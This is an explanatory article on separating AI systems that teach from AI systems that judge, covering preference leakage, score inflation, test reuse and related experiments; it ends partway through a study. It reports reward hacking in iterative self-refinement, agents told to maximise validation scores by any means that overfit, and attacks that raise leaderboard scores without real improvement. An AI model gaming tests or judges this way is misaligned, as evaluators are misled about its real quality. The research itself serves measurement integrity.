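# Information barriers between AI systems that teach and AI systems that judge

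## What it means to separate teaching from judging

An information barrier is a rule or technical measure that stops information passing between two roles. Banks and law firms have used such barriers, often called Chinese walls, for decades. AI systems that teach and AI systems that judge may need them too. AI systems teach by tutoring students, writing training data for other models and helping to run training. They judge by grading essays, scoring answers on benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models) and assessing new models before release. When one model or one company does both jobs for the same learner, the learner's score can rise without the learner improving.

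An AI system might comment on successive drafts of a student's essay and then grade the final version. Products close to this exist. On Sparkspace, a writing platform for schools, an AI tutor coaches students through an assignment without writing it for them, and the teacher gets draft grade reports on a dashboard. A student who follows the tutor's advice will drift towards the kind of writing that the system rates highly. That writing may also be better, but the grade can't show whether it is, because a system that overrates vivid adjectives would coach the student to add them and then grade the essay higher for including them.

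The same thing can happen without a human student. A research team that cannot pay for thousands of human-written answers might collect answers from a large model, train a small chatbot on them and use the large model to score the result. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes an early case that comes close. The team trained a small chatbot, for about $300, on some 70,000 conversations that users of OpenAI's ChatGPT had shared online. GPT-4, also from OpenAI, then scored its answers to 80 questions. Vicuna got 92% of ChatGPT's total and, in a separate pairing, 655.5 points to 664 for Google's Bard. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". A judge that favours OpenAI-style answers would raise Vicuna's score relative to Bard's, though hardly relative to ChatGPT's, and nobody can tell from the totals how much this affected the Bard result.

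A teaching system is an AI system that tutors a person, or that supplies data, feedback or help for training another model. In these cases, the teaching systems are the tutor and ChatGPT. A judging system, or judge, is an AI system that scores a person's work or a model's output. The judges here are the essay grader and GPT-4. The learner is the human student or model that is taught and then measured. Vicuna is a student model, which is a model trained on another model's outputs.

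### Some machine-learning terms

A model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of its network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these numbers using examples. Two chatbots that run on identical weights are the same model, even if one is told to act as a patient tutor and the other as a strict examiner.

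Training starts with pre-training on a very large, general body of data. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a narrower job. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US congressional commission on China wrote for lawmakers, gives the example of a video-captioning model that ByteDance fine-tuned from an Alibaba model. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses "synthetic data" to mean any training data produced by another AI system.

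The context window is the text a model can draw on while it produces an answer, such as its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has attached. This text affects the answer but does not change the model's weights. A new conversation does not include the text of an earlier one unless a person or a program adds it.

A reward model takes a problem and a response and returns a number for the quality of the response. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, set out the usual way to train one from comparisons. People look at two responses and pick the better, and the training pushes the scores *r* of responses A and B towards the rule

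P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A, and a two-point lead for A means about 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. A score from such a model therefore has no fixed zero and means little outside a comparison.

Developers use these scores to train another model, to filter training data, and to pick the best of several answers. In the first two uses, the judge becomes part of the teaching. An AI judge in the ordinary sense is simpler. It is usually a general language model that is shown one answer and asked to score it, or shown two and asked to choose between them. Whether a model counts as a teacher or a judge therefore depends on how people use its output, and the same model can be both.

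### The leakage channels

A leakage channel is a route by which information or shared preferences pass between teacher and judge. Shared weights are the most direct. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use the title phrase for a judge's bias towards student models trained on data from a related model. They had GPT-4o write answers to 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned a small model on those answers, and then used GPT-4o as one of the small model's judges. Any bias in the weights that shaped the teaching answers also shapes the scores. The sharing can be partial and hard to spot. By the end of 2025, according to USCC, developers had posted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, so two products with unrelated brand names may both derive from Qwen models.

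A teacher and a judge with different weights can still have learned from the same training data. This is probably true of two models from one family, which developers typically build to a common design and pre-train on overlapping material. In one test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the training answers and GPT-4-turbo was the judge. Outsiders can rarely check for shared training data, since most developers do not disclose what they train on.

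Two AI systems share context when the same material appears in both of their context windows. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge of personal essays for college applications over five rounds of editing, and varied how many earlier rounds each role saw. The judge's scores diverged from those of human graders when both roles saw the same history, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the histories differed. The weights were identical in both conditions, so in this experiment the shared history had an effect that shared weights alone did not.

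A common vendor can also link the two roles. The testing organisation ETS was doing this before chatbots. Its undated product description, *e-rater® Scoring Engine*, says the same engine provides scores and feedback in a writing-practice service and in practice versions of the GRE and TOEFL, and scores essays alongside human raters in the real tests, so candidates can practise with one of their graders. Newer platforms sell wider bundles. Maggioncalda's *Coursera launches a new suite of Academic Integrity features*, for example, announced new functions for an AI tutor together with a tool that generates grades from assignment rubrics. A common vendor does not prove that the two tools run on one model or exchange data, but it leaves that decision largely to the company, and a customer may have no way to check.

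Shared staff and tools can also link teaching to judging. The people who trained Vicuna also devised the eight categories of test question, prompted GPT-4 to write the questions, selected ten per category and wrote the prompts under which GPT-4 graded the answers. Even if no file leaks, people who know what their model does well can unknowingly choose questions that suit it. LMSYS described the questions as ones "that baseline models struggle with". That is a sensible aim for a hard test, but it may bias a comparison between Vicuna and those baselines.

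These channels need very different barriers. Clearing a context window takes almost no effort. Avoiding shared weights requires using a different model as the judge, which may be a worse one. A shared vendor has to be handled through contracts and purchasing. Overlap in training data is hard to address because someone has to know about it first.

### Which way the information flows

Information can pass from the judge to the teacher, including the judge's preferences, its marking scheme or the test questions. In education this is often an advertised feature. The help desk at LSUA, a Louisiana university, explains that the AI assistant in Turnitin Clarity, a writing tool for students, can use the assignment's rubric to guide its feedback. The AI Grader sold by the writing-software company Grammarly also accepts a rubric from the student. The University at Buffalo warns in a guide for faculty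 that students can also give the tool the name of the instructor who will mark the paper, and that the tool then looks the instructor up. Grammarly replies that the tool is no "replica" of the professor and that students should not treat its grade as a direct prediction.

A model's test is contaminated when the model's training data includes test material or close copies of it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student who has peeked at the exam paper, and describes a barrier against it. Google placed a Gemini model and outside evaluators' confidential benchmarks together in a sealed computing environment, where the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test prompts. Earlier evaluations of this kind also tried to keep the test from the developer, but they relied on contracts and promises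 not to log the prompts rather than on engineering.

Information can also pass from the teacher to the judge, which can distort the marking even if the questions stay secret. The judge may receive the teacher's name or the history of the coaching. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested the effect of a name and found that all ten AI judges gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. Compared with blind marking, six of them both raised scores for text labelled as their own and lowered scores for text labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. Removing the label is an easy barrier to set up, but it leaves the writing style in place, and a student model can carry its teacher's formatting and tone into every answer.

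### Feedback for learning and scores for certification

Whether a flow of information between judge and teacher does harm depends on who will use the result. Feedback is for the learner, and a tutor who knows what good work looks like on this assignment gives better feedback. A certifying score is for someone who did not watch the teaching and will act on the number, such as an employer, a university or a regulator. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) draws a similar line between exam systems, which have to rank and certify, and personalised feedback, where language models might support teaching. If the tutor had the exam's marking scheme, the learner may have lost nothing, but the employer has a score that looks like a measure of writing in general and covers only the points on the scheme.

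A barrier on the feedback side can withhold information that makes feedback better, and one trial offers some evidence of this. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Students whose assistants worked from AI suggestions produced better revisions than students who got feedback from humans alone. The researchers credit this partly to detailed rubrics that the instructors had refined over several rounds. That explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test the effect of the rubrics separately. A strict barrier would have kept the AI system from using them.

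Some designs share only part of the grader's information with students. The GPT-4 grader in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) had correct and incorrect sample answers for each question. It told students how to improve but was instructed not to give them the right answer straight away. ETS limits the information by releasing it late. Its practice service includes retired GRE and TOEFL prompts with their scoring guides, so students train on real material that is no longer used in the tests.

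Everyday tools tend to blur the distinction between teaching and judging. Arizona State University's *PowerGrader* uses a single rubric to draft both a grade and feedback, and the instructor can edit or override either. The AI grade is a suggestion as long as the instructor reads the work. If an instructor with 200 essays accepts every draft without reading the work, the tool is certifying grades as well as giving feedback, even though its settings are the same.

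### Measuring the damage

Measurement integrity is the property that a score changes only when the quality it should measure changes. Score inflation is a rise in a score beyond the rise in that quality. If teaching raises the score by ΔS and the quality by ΔQ, on the same scale, the inflation is ΔS − ΔQ. Suppose an AI coaches a student on an essay and then raises its grade for the essay from 6 to 8, while careful graders with no link to the coaching would raise theirs from 6 to 6.5. The student has improved by half a point, and the other point and a half is inflation. An open channel between teacher and judge does not prove inflation, since a tutor with the rubric may have taught the student to write better.

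Researchers don't observe ΔQ directly, so they usually substitute human ratings or the scores of an unrelated judge. Human graders disagree with one another, and an unrelated judge may be less able than the related one, in which case a gap between the two judges' scores reflects a difference in skill rather than favouritism. Li and colleagues guard against this second problem by requiring, in their definition, that the comparison judge be about as good at assessing quality as the related one.

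AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model as judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 positions higher than LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes. It also ranked the GPT-4 judge itself one position higher. This is thin evidence of score inflation, because it covers only three Vicuna models and the two rankings differ in their questions as well as their judges. But it gives an idea of the measurements needed to determine which channels inflate scores, by how much, and which barriers reduce the inflation.

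## What theory predicts about leakage between teacher and judge

A score can rise faster than quality for two reasons. The teacher and judge may make the same mistakes, so teaching that exploits the teacher's mistakes also raises the score the judge gives. Or a developer may consult one test so often that the learner comes to fit its questions. Adding questions to the test reduces the effect of reuse, but not of shared mistakes.

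### When teacher and judge make the same mistakes

Suppose a teaching system writes 16 drafts of an answer and keeps the one it rates highest, to use as a training example or to show a student. Each draft has a true quality Q. The teacher's rating is T = Q + e_T and the judge's score is J = Q + e_J, where both errors average zero and neither depends on quality. The correlation between the errors, ρ, is 1 if teacher and judge err identically and 0 if their errors are unrelated. A shared tendency to overrate long answers would raise ρ.

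To keep the arithmetic simple, let Q and the two errors follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, each with a variance of 1. A draft that the teacher rates highly is then partly good and partly lucky. Quality and error vary equally, so they contribute equally on average: a draft rated t points above the mean is really t/2 points better, and the teacher's error supplies the other t/2. The judge's error follows the teacher's error in proportion to ρ. The expected rise in the judge's score is therefore

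t/2 + ρt/2.

The first term is real improvement and the second is score inflation. Dividing the second by the total gives the spurious share of the gain, ρ/(1 + ρ).

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The teacher's ratings have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41 and the winning draft's rating is on average about 2.50 points above the mean. Half of that, 1.25 points, is true quality.

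| Correlation ρ | True gain | Gain in the judge's score | Inflation | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 0.37 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |

The true gain is the same in every row because the teacher picks the same draft whoever judges it. Using an unrelated judge makes the measurement more accurate but doesn't change the teaching.

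The shares in the table depend on how much the drafts differ in quality. If r is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of quality, the spurious share becomes ρr/(1 + ρr). Sixteen answers from one model to an easy question may all be about equally good, which raises r. If the variance of the errors is four times that of quality, a correlation of 0.3 makes 55% of the gain spurious. Under the normal distributions assumed here, writing more drafts doesn't change the share, because the true gain and the inflation grow in proportion. But if a rare kind of draft badly fools both teacher and judge, a larger pool is more likely to contain one, and it will probably win.

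### When developers reuse a test

A held-out test is kept from every person and system involved in training. If a learner would pass half of all such questions, its score on a held-out test of n = 400 pass/fail questions will typically be about 2.5 points above or below 50%, and these errors average to zero across many such tests.

Chance errors in the score stop averaging out once the developer starts using the score to choose changes. The developer makes a change, keeps it if the score goes up, and then tries another. Some of the changes kept are real improvements, and others only suit the 400 test questions. The score drifts above what the learner would get on new questions, even though nobody has seen the test questions. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

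*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises a test score without improving performance on other questions. The attacker submits random answer sheets for a yes/no test and keeps those that score at least 50%. The final submission answers each question by majority vote of the kept sheets. On average, these sheets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their slight advantages. With 400 random sheets and 400 questions, the vote would get about 71% right by a normal approximation, but would average only 50% on other questions. In general, the inflation grows at least as fast as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions.

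An analyst can do something similar without bad intentions. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who had 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 attributes and a yes/no label, all random noise. As a precaution, the analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out records, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

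### Barriers that ration feedback

Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called a reusable holdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the held-out data only through a program. For each question the analyst asks, such as how accurate a classifier is, the program computes the answer on both sets. If the two answers are close, it returns the training answer, and the analyst learns only that the held-out answer is close to it. If they are far apart, the program returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. Noise in both the comparison and the answer hides the influence of any single record, a property known as differential privacy, so the analyst can't fit a classifier to individual records. In the noise simulation, this kept the reported accuracy within about four points of the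 held-out accuracy and largely prevented overfitting. When the researchers planted 20 informative attributes, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. A leaderboard that uses it publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. With a margin of one percentage point, the score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions come in. All the participant learns from the leaderboard is when the improvements came and how large they were. That short list has few possible versions, so there are few models the participant could end up submitting, and ordinary statistics can bound the error in all their scores at once.

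The Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). If the number of submissions, k, rises from a thousand to a million, this bound grows by about a quarter, while √(k/n) grows about 32-fold. However, participants learn nothing about a submission that falls short, so the Ladder would work poorly as a tutor.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can overfit severely when the test is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. A developer who submits many model variants under different names would be in much the same position.

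### Counting the leaked bits

Both barriers rest on the principle that limiting the information early analyses reveal about the data limits the bias in later ones. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews this principle. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) expressed it as a formula, and *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) extended the formula to learning algorithms. The formula uses mutual information, I, which here measures how much the choice of the final model reveals about the test. If the developer chose the model without any feedback from the test, I is zero.

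Let Δ be the amount by which the chosen model's expected score on the reused test exceeds its expected score on a fresh one. A standard inequality in information theory says that, for any positive number λ,

I ≥ λΔ − λ²s²/2,

where s measures how widely a test score varies by chance. The right-hand side is largest at λ = Δ/s², and putting that in gives Δ ≤ s√(2I). For the average of n independent pass/fail questions, s² is at most 1/(4n). The inequality counts information in natural units, and b bits are b ln 2 of those. The expected bias is therefore at most

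√(b ln 2 / 2n).

On a 400-question test, one leaked bit can add at most about 3 percentage points to the expected score, and 20 bits can add at most about 13. A developer could collect 20 bits by asking 20 times whether the newest version beats the previous one. The test would need about 69,000 questions to limit the gain from 20 bits to one percentage point.

The limit can be fairly close to the real effect. Picking the best of 16 models reveals at most four bits, which allows a bias of up to 5.9 points on 400 questions. If the 16 models are guessing independently, the winner's score will be about 4.4 points too high on average. Russo and Zou show that the limit becomes exact for choices like this as the number of candidates grows. In most other cases the limit is a worst case, because a developer may ignore the leaked information or use it to make real improvements.

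Exact scores use up the information allowance quickly. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition built on abstract puzzles, acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). A count out of 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits, so 44 such counts could have given a developer enough information to push the theoretical limit on overfitting above 100 points, where it rules nothing out. Keeping the tasks secret therefore didn't guarantee that developers couldn't overfit to them, though this doesn't show that anyone did.

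### What happened on image benchmarks and Kaggle

Researchers who looked for adaptive overfitting mostly found little. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are two image-recognition benchmarks that the field had been reusing for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for them, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

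This looks like overfitting, but the new images could also have been harder, so the researchers compared older and newer models. Newer models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test, so overfitting should have hurt them most, but they lost less accuracy than older ones. Each point of progress on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of the models barely changed. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced much of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication matched new images to old ones. After correction for this bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

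Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. It splits each test set, usually at random, into a public part, used for the scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, used to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Even among the best submissions, the possible overfitting was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or splits that weren't random. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) presents competitions in which public and private scores clearly diverge, but it includes some because their gaps were the largest, so it can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are.

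Real developers do much less damage than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Another explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing image models give very similar answers, which makes a test last longer. Similarity between a teacher and its judge, however, undermines a test.

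### Newer checks on language models

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) repeated the fresh-test idea with GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8k. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's questions tended to drop more, which suggests contamination rather than repeated scoring as the cause.

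Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of breaking the textbook rule against tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 small models on five benchmarks, three of them language tasks, and chose training settings such as the learning rate by either the test score or the score on separate validation data. Choosing by the test score inflated results, but often by less than other sources of chance variation, and in many cases both methods picked the same model. Rankings stayed almost the same when every competitor tuned on the test set, but comparisons were unfair when only one side did.

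Developers of language models often tune the prompt instead of the weights. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a broad question-answering benchmark. They found that scoring the winning prompt on the same questions used to select it could overstate its performance, and could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. They propose freezing a shortlist of prompts and taking a separate pool of questions, then using one part of the pool to weigh the prompts and the rest to score them, and repeating this over many random splits.

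AI agents now do this kind of tuning themselves, and much faster than people. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from a validation set. Scores on that set stayed close to scores on data the agents never had access to. One-bit feedback, which indicated only whether a model had beaten the previous best, worked as well as full numerical scores. With one-bit feedback, the two scores differed by 0 to 1.9 points on the five classification tasks.

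The researchers then gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. In some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels to encourage memorising. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. The same kind of agent overfitted badly only with the wide channel, much as the information bound would suggest, but the instructions also became more aggressive when the access widened.

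Feedback on several criteria at once is more worrying. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) points out that the Ladder's protection depends on new records being rare. If a leaderboard scores many tasks separately, a submission can set a record under one weighting of the tasks without being best overall, and each record reveals something about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the number of test questions needed in the worst case grows with √k instead of log k.

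Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions that sent each prompt at random to one of two models, then combined the submissions by majority vote. The 90th percentile of the gap between scores on reused and fresh questions averaged 4.1 points across the benchmarks when the leaderboard announced only overall records. It averaged 8.4 points when the leaderboard also showed task-by-task results for any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The attack won on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials with the less detailed feedback and 95% with the more detailed feedback. Ordinary developers don't behave like this, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work runs into the problem. But a grading rubric with ten criteria gives the more detailed kind of feedback, which good teaching depends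 on.

### When the learner trains on the judge's outputs

The reassuring results on test reuse say little about a learner that has trained on its judge's outputs. The gap between a score and true quality has two parts:

score − quality = (score on this test − judge's average score on fresh questions) + (judge's average score on fresh questions − quality).

The information bound limits only the first part. On ImageNet the second part was a minor worry, because people had labelled the images and the labels didn't depend on the model under test. But suppose an AI judge overrates bulleted lists and a student model has picked up the habit from the judge's own answers. The judge will overrate the student on every question, including questions written after training ended. No test material has leaked, so b is zero and the bound correctly gives zero bias from reuse, but the score is still inflated.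 Sealing or replacing the test would not help. A replication like the one by Recht and colleagues would not detect the problem if the same judge graded both tests.

The shared-error model covers this second part, but training doesn't fully fit its assumptions either. The model assumes that the teacher picks once from a fixed pool of drafts. A learner in training keeps producing new drafts, and each round starts from what the last round rewarded. As the learner nears the limit of its ability, real quality becomes harder to improve, while there may still be plenty of room to raise the judge's score. This increases r in the formula. With identical errors and r = 4, 80% of the gain is spurious, so the spurious share can exceed the 50% in the table. The model also assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, which means that selection can't make the learner worse on average. If the judge scores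 confident answers above correct ones, training can lower quality while the score goes up.

The explanations for why test reuse does so little harm don't apply here either. A researcher may ignore a gain of a tenth of a point, but a training algorithm adjusts the weights in response to differences of any size. Training data can also carry far more information than leaderboard scores. The student models of Li and colleagues learned from 30,000 complete answers by a model that later judged them. If any of those answers bear on the test questions, they may leak too many bits for the bound to be useful. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their guarantee, which requires that the agent learn about the validation data only through the feedback they control. A model that memorised some of that data in pre-training would bypass the barrier.

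Fregonara and colleagues found that rankings were stable when every competitor had tuned on the test. But models related to the judge have an advantage that other competitors lack, so the ranking can change even if the judge applies the same standard to every competitor.

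## Experiments on judges that share a model or training data with the teacher

Li and colleagues measured the advantage a student model gets from a judge related to its teacher by training copies of the same small model on different teachers' answers. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They started from the pre-trained models because the chat versions might already have been trained on another model's outputs.

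Each teacher then judged pairs of answers, written by two students to the same question, and picked the better one. The questions were the 500 in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and the 805 in AlpacaEval 2.0. If the judges responded only to quality and were equally good at assessing it, each student would get about the same share of wins from every judge.

### The preference leakage score

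The preference leakage score measures how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students. Suppose judge A's student meets judge B's student. Let a be the win rate of A's student when A judges, and b its win rate in the same match when B judges. With m = (a + b)/2, the relative excess for A's student is

(a − m)/m.

The score is the average of this excess and the corresponding excess for B's student. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other's student 40%, then a is 60%, b is 40% and m is 50%. The excess is 10/50, or 20%, for both students, so the score is 20%.

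In one match on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o picked its own Mistral student over Gemini's student 55.1% of the time, but Gemini picked GPT-4o's student only 36.8% of the time. The score was 18.4%. When win rates are near 50%, the score is close to the percentage-point gap between the two judges' win rates, which was 18.3 here.

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. The LLaMA and Gemini pair scored 16.4% and 21.9%. The GPT-4o and LLaMA pair scored −0.1% and 1.7%, so those two judges hardly disagreed. The exact scores depend on how the judges' instructions are worded. Rewording the instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% and slightly lowered their AlpacaEval score.

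### Relatedness and training method

Li and colleagues then varied how the teacher and judge were related, using only Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families. The GPT side of each comparison is given as an example.

| Connection between judge and teacher | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o teaches and judges | 23.6% |
| Teacher derived from the judge, new prompts | A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers teaches, GPT-4o judges | 22.3% |
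| Teacher derived from the judge, same prompts | As above, reusing the original prompts | 19.3% |
| Same series | GPT-4o teaches, GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-4o teaches, GPT-3.5 Turbo judges | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the student learned from a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o, without training on any of GPT-4o's own answers. The bias was almost as large as with direct teaching. A developer who buys training data could therefore have this problem without knowing it if the supplier's model had learned from the judge.

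The small scores for the more distant relatives are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an older and weaker judge than GPT-4o, and a judge that often picks at random gives win rates near 50%. That would shrink the score even if the judge's underlying preferences were the same. The scores probably decline down the table both because the judges are less closely related to the teacher and because they are weaker judges.

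The training method mattered too. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave the 23.6% in the table. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the better answer of a pair, gave 5.2%. In that version the teacher only chose between two ready-made answers, and the students had already been fine-tuned on human-written text. Students seem to pick up much more of a teacher's taste from its full answers than from its choices. Placing four of the teacher's examples in the student's prompt, without any training, gave −2.7%.

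The researchers replaced part of the teacher's answers in the training data with human-written answers or with answers from a mixture of other models. The score rose in proportion to the share that still came from the related teacher, and there was no threshold below which the bias vanished.

Smaller students generally showed more of it. A Qwen-2.5 student with 3 billion weights scored 35.4%, against 27.9% for the 14-billion version. Contamination, by contrast, tends to affect larger models more, because they memorise more test material. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly picks up the surface patterns its teacher repeats most, such as formatting, which a related judge might reward.

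### What the judge responds to

The judges seemed unable to recognise their own students' answers. When asked whether a single answer came from a model they had taught, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet BERT, a much older and smaller language model, learned to tell the three students' answers apart with 82% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. The answers clearly contained traces of the teachers, and the judges could favour these traces without being able to identify them, so asking a judge whether it recognises a student is a poor test for bias.

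The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming. Style accounts for part of it. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For LLaMA and Gemini, either change lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. The rest of the bias may come from what the answers include and leave out, which this kind of rewriting would not change.

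Li and colleagues also tried to correct the judge. They collected human-labelled comparisons that included answers from GPT-4's students, such as Vicuna. Their measure, error bias, is the rate at which the judge wrongly picks the related answer minus the rate at which it wrongly rejects it. For example, a judge that picks the related answer in 30% of the cases where people preferred the other one, and rejects it in 12% of the cases where people preferred it, has an error bias of 18 points.

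The error bias started at 17.8. It was 18.3 when the judge was told to be impartial, 18.7 with paraphrasing, and 15.6 when the judge reasoned step by step. Only contextual calibration made a large difference, reducing the error bias to 7.3. This method estimates the judge's bias from similar comparisons that were held back, then adjusts new verdicts accordingly. The researchers call these results preliminary. The failure of paraphrasing is also somewhat at odds with the success of removing style, though the two tests used different students and different measures.

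The study's only evidence from public leaderboards is the small rise of the Vicuna models on AlpacaEval 2.0. A larger test would require knowing the teacher of each model on the leaderboard.

### What the score cannot show

The preference leakage score compares judges with each other and not with human preferences, so it can't detect a bias that both judges share. Suppose people would split the wins evenly between two students, but both judges give 70% to the one that writes longer answers. The score would be zero, even though both judges inflate that student's win rate by 20 percentage points. The near-zero result for GPT-4o and LLaMA could therefore mean that neither favours its own student, or that both overrate the same answers.

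A small human evaluation suggests that LLaMA is a fairly neutral judge. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their majority vote, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA. A win rate from 100 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the evaluation can support this ranking but not a precise estimate of each judge's bias.

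The score can also be positive when no judge is biased. Suppose GPT-4o's student really is better, and GPT-4o, as the more discerning judge, gives it 70% of the wins. A weaker judge, guessing more often, gives it 55%. The score is 16%, though the judges differ only in skill. Guessing moves a win rate towards 50% but not past it, so a difference in skill can't explain the AlpacaEval match described above, where one judge put GPT-4o's student above 50% and the other put it well below.

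*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) is fairly close to a replication, using judges that process images as well as text. Four models built on Qwen tended to favour one another, with a positive bias in 9 of 12 pairings. Coin flips would produce nine or more about 7% of the time, so this is only suggestive. LLaVA-1.5, an open image-and-text model, favoured two successors whose developers had reused parts of its training pipeline or data descended from it. This resembles the bias towards derived models in Li and colleagues' study.

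Some researchers already build an information barrier into their experiments. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank children's stories by how well they fitted a given culture. One AI judge supplied the training scores. A judge from another model family supplied the final scores, and the team did not use it for training, prompt tuning or model selection. They call this design "leakage-free". It prevents direct reuse of the training judge's scores, but any preference that the two model families share would still affect the final scores.

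### A dental coach with no detectable favouritism

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for favouritism by AI judges towards related models and found none. They were developing an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 practice scenarios with coaching replies. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on up to 3,800 of these and kept 200 for testing. Five AI judges then scored the trained models' replies on seven criteria, including correctness, completeness and safety.

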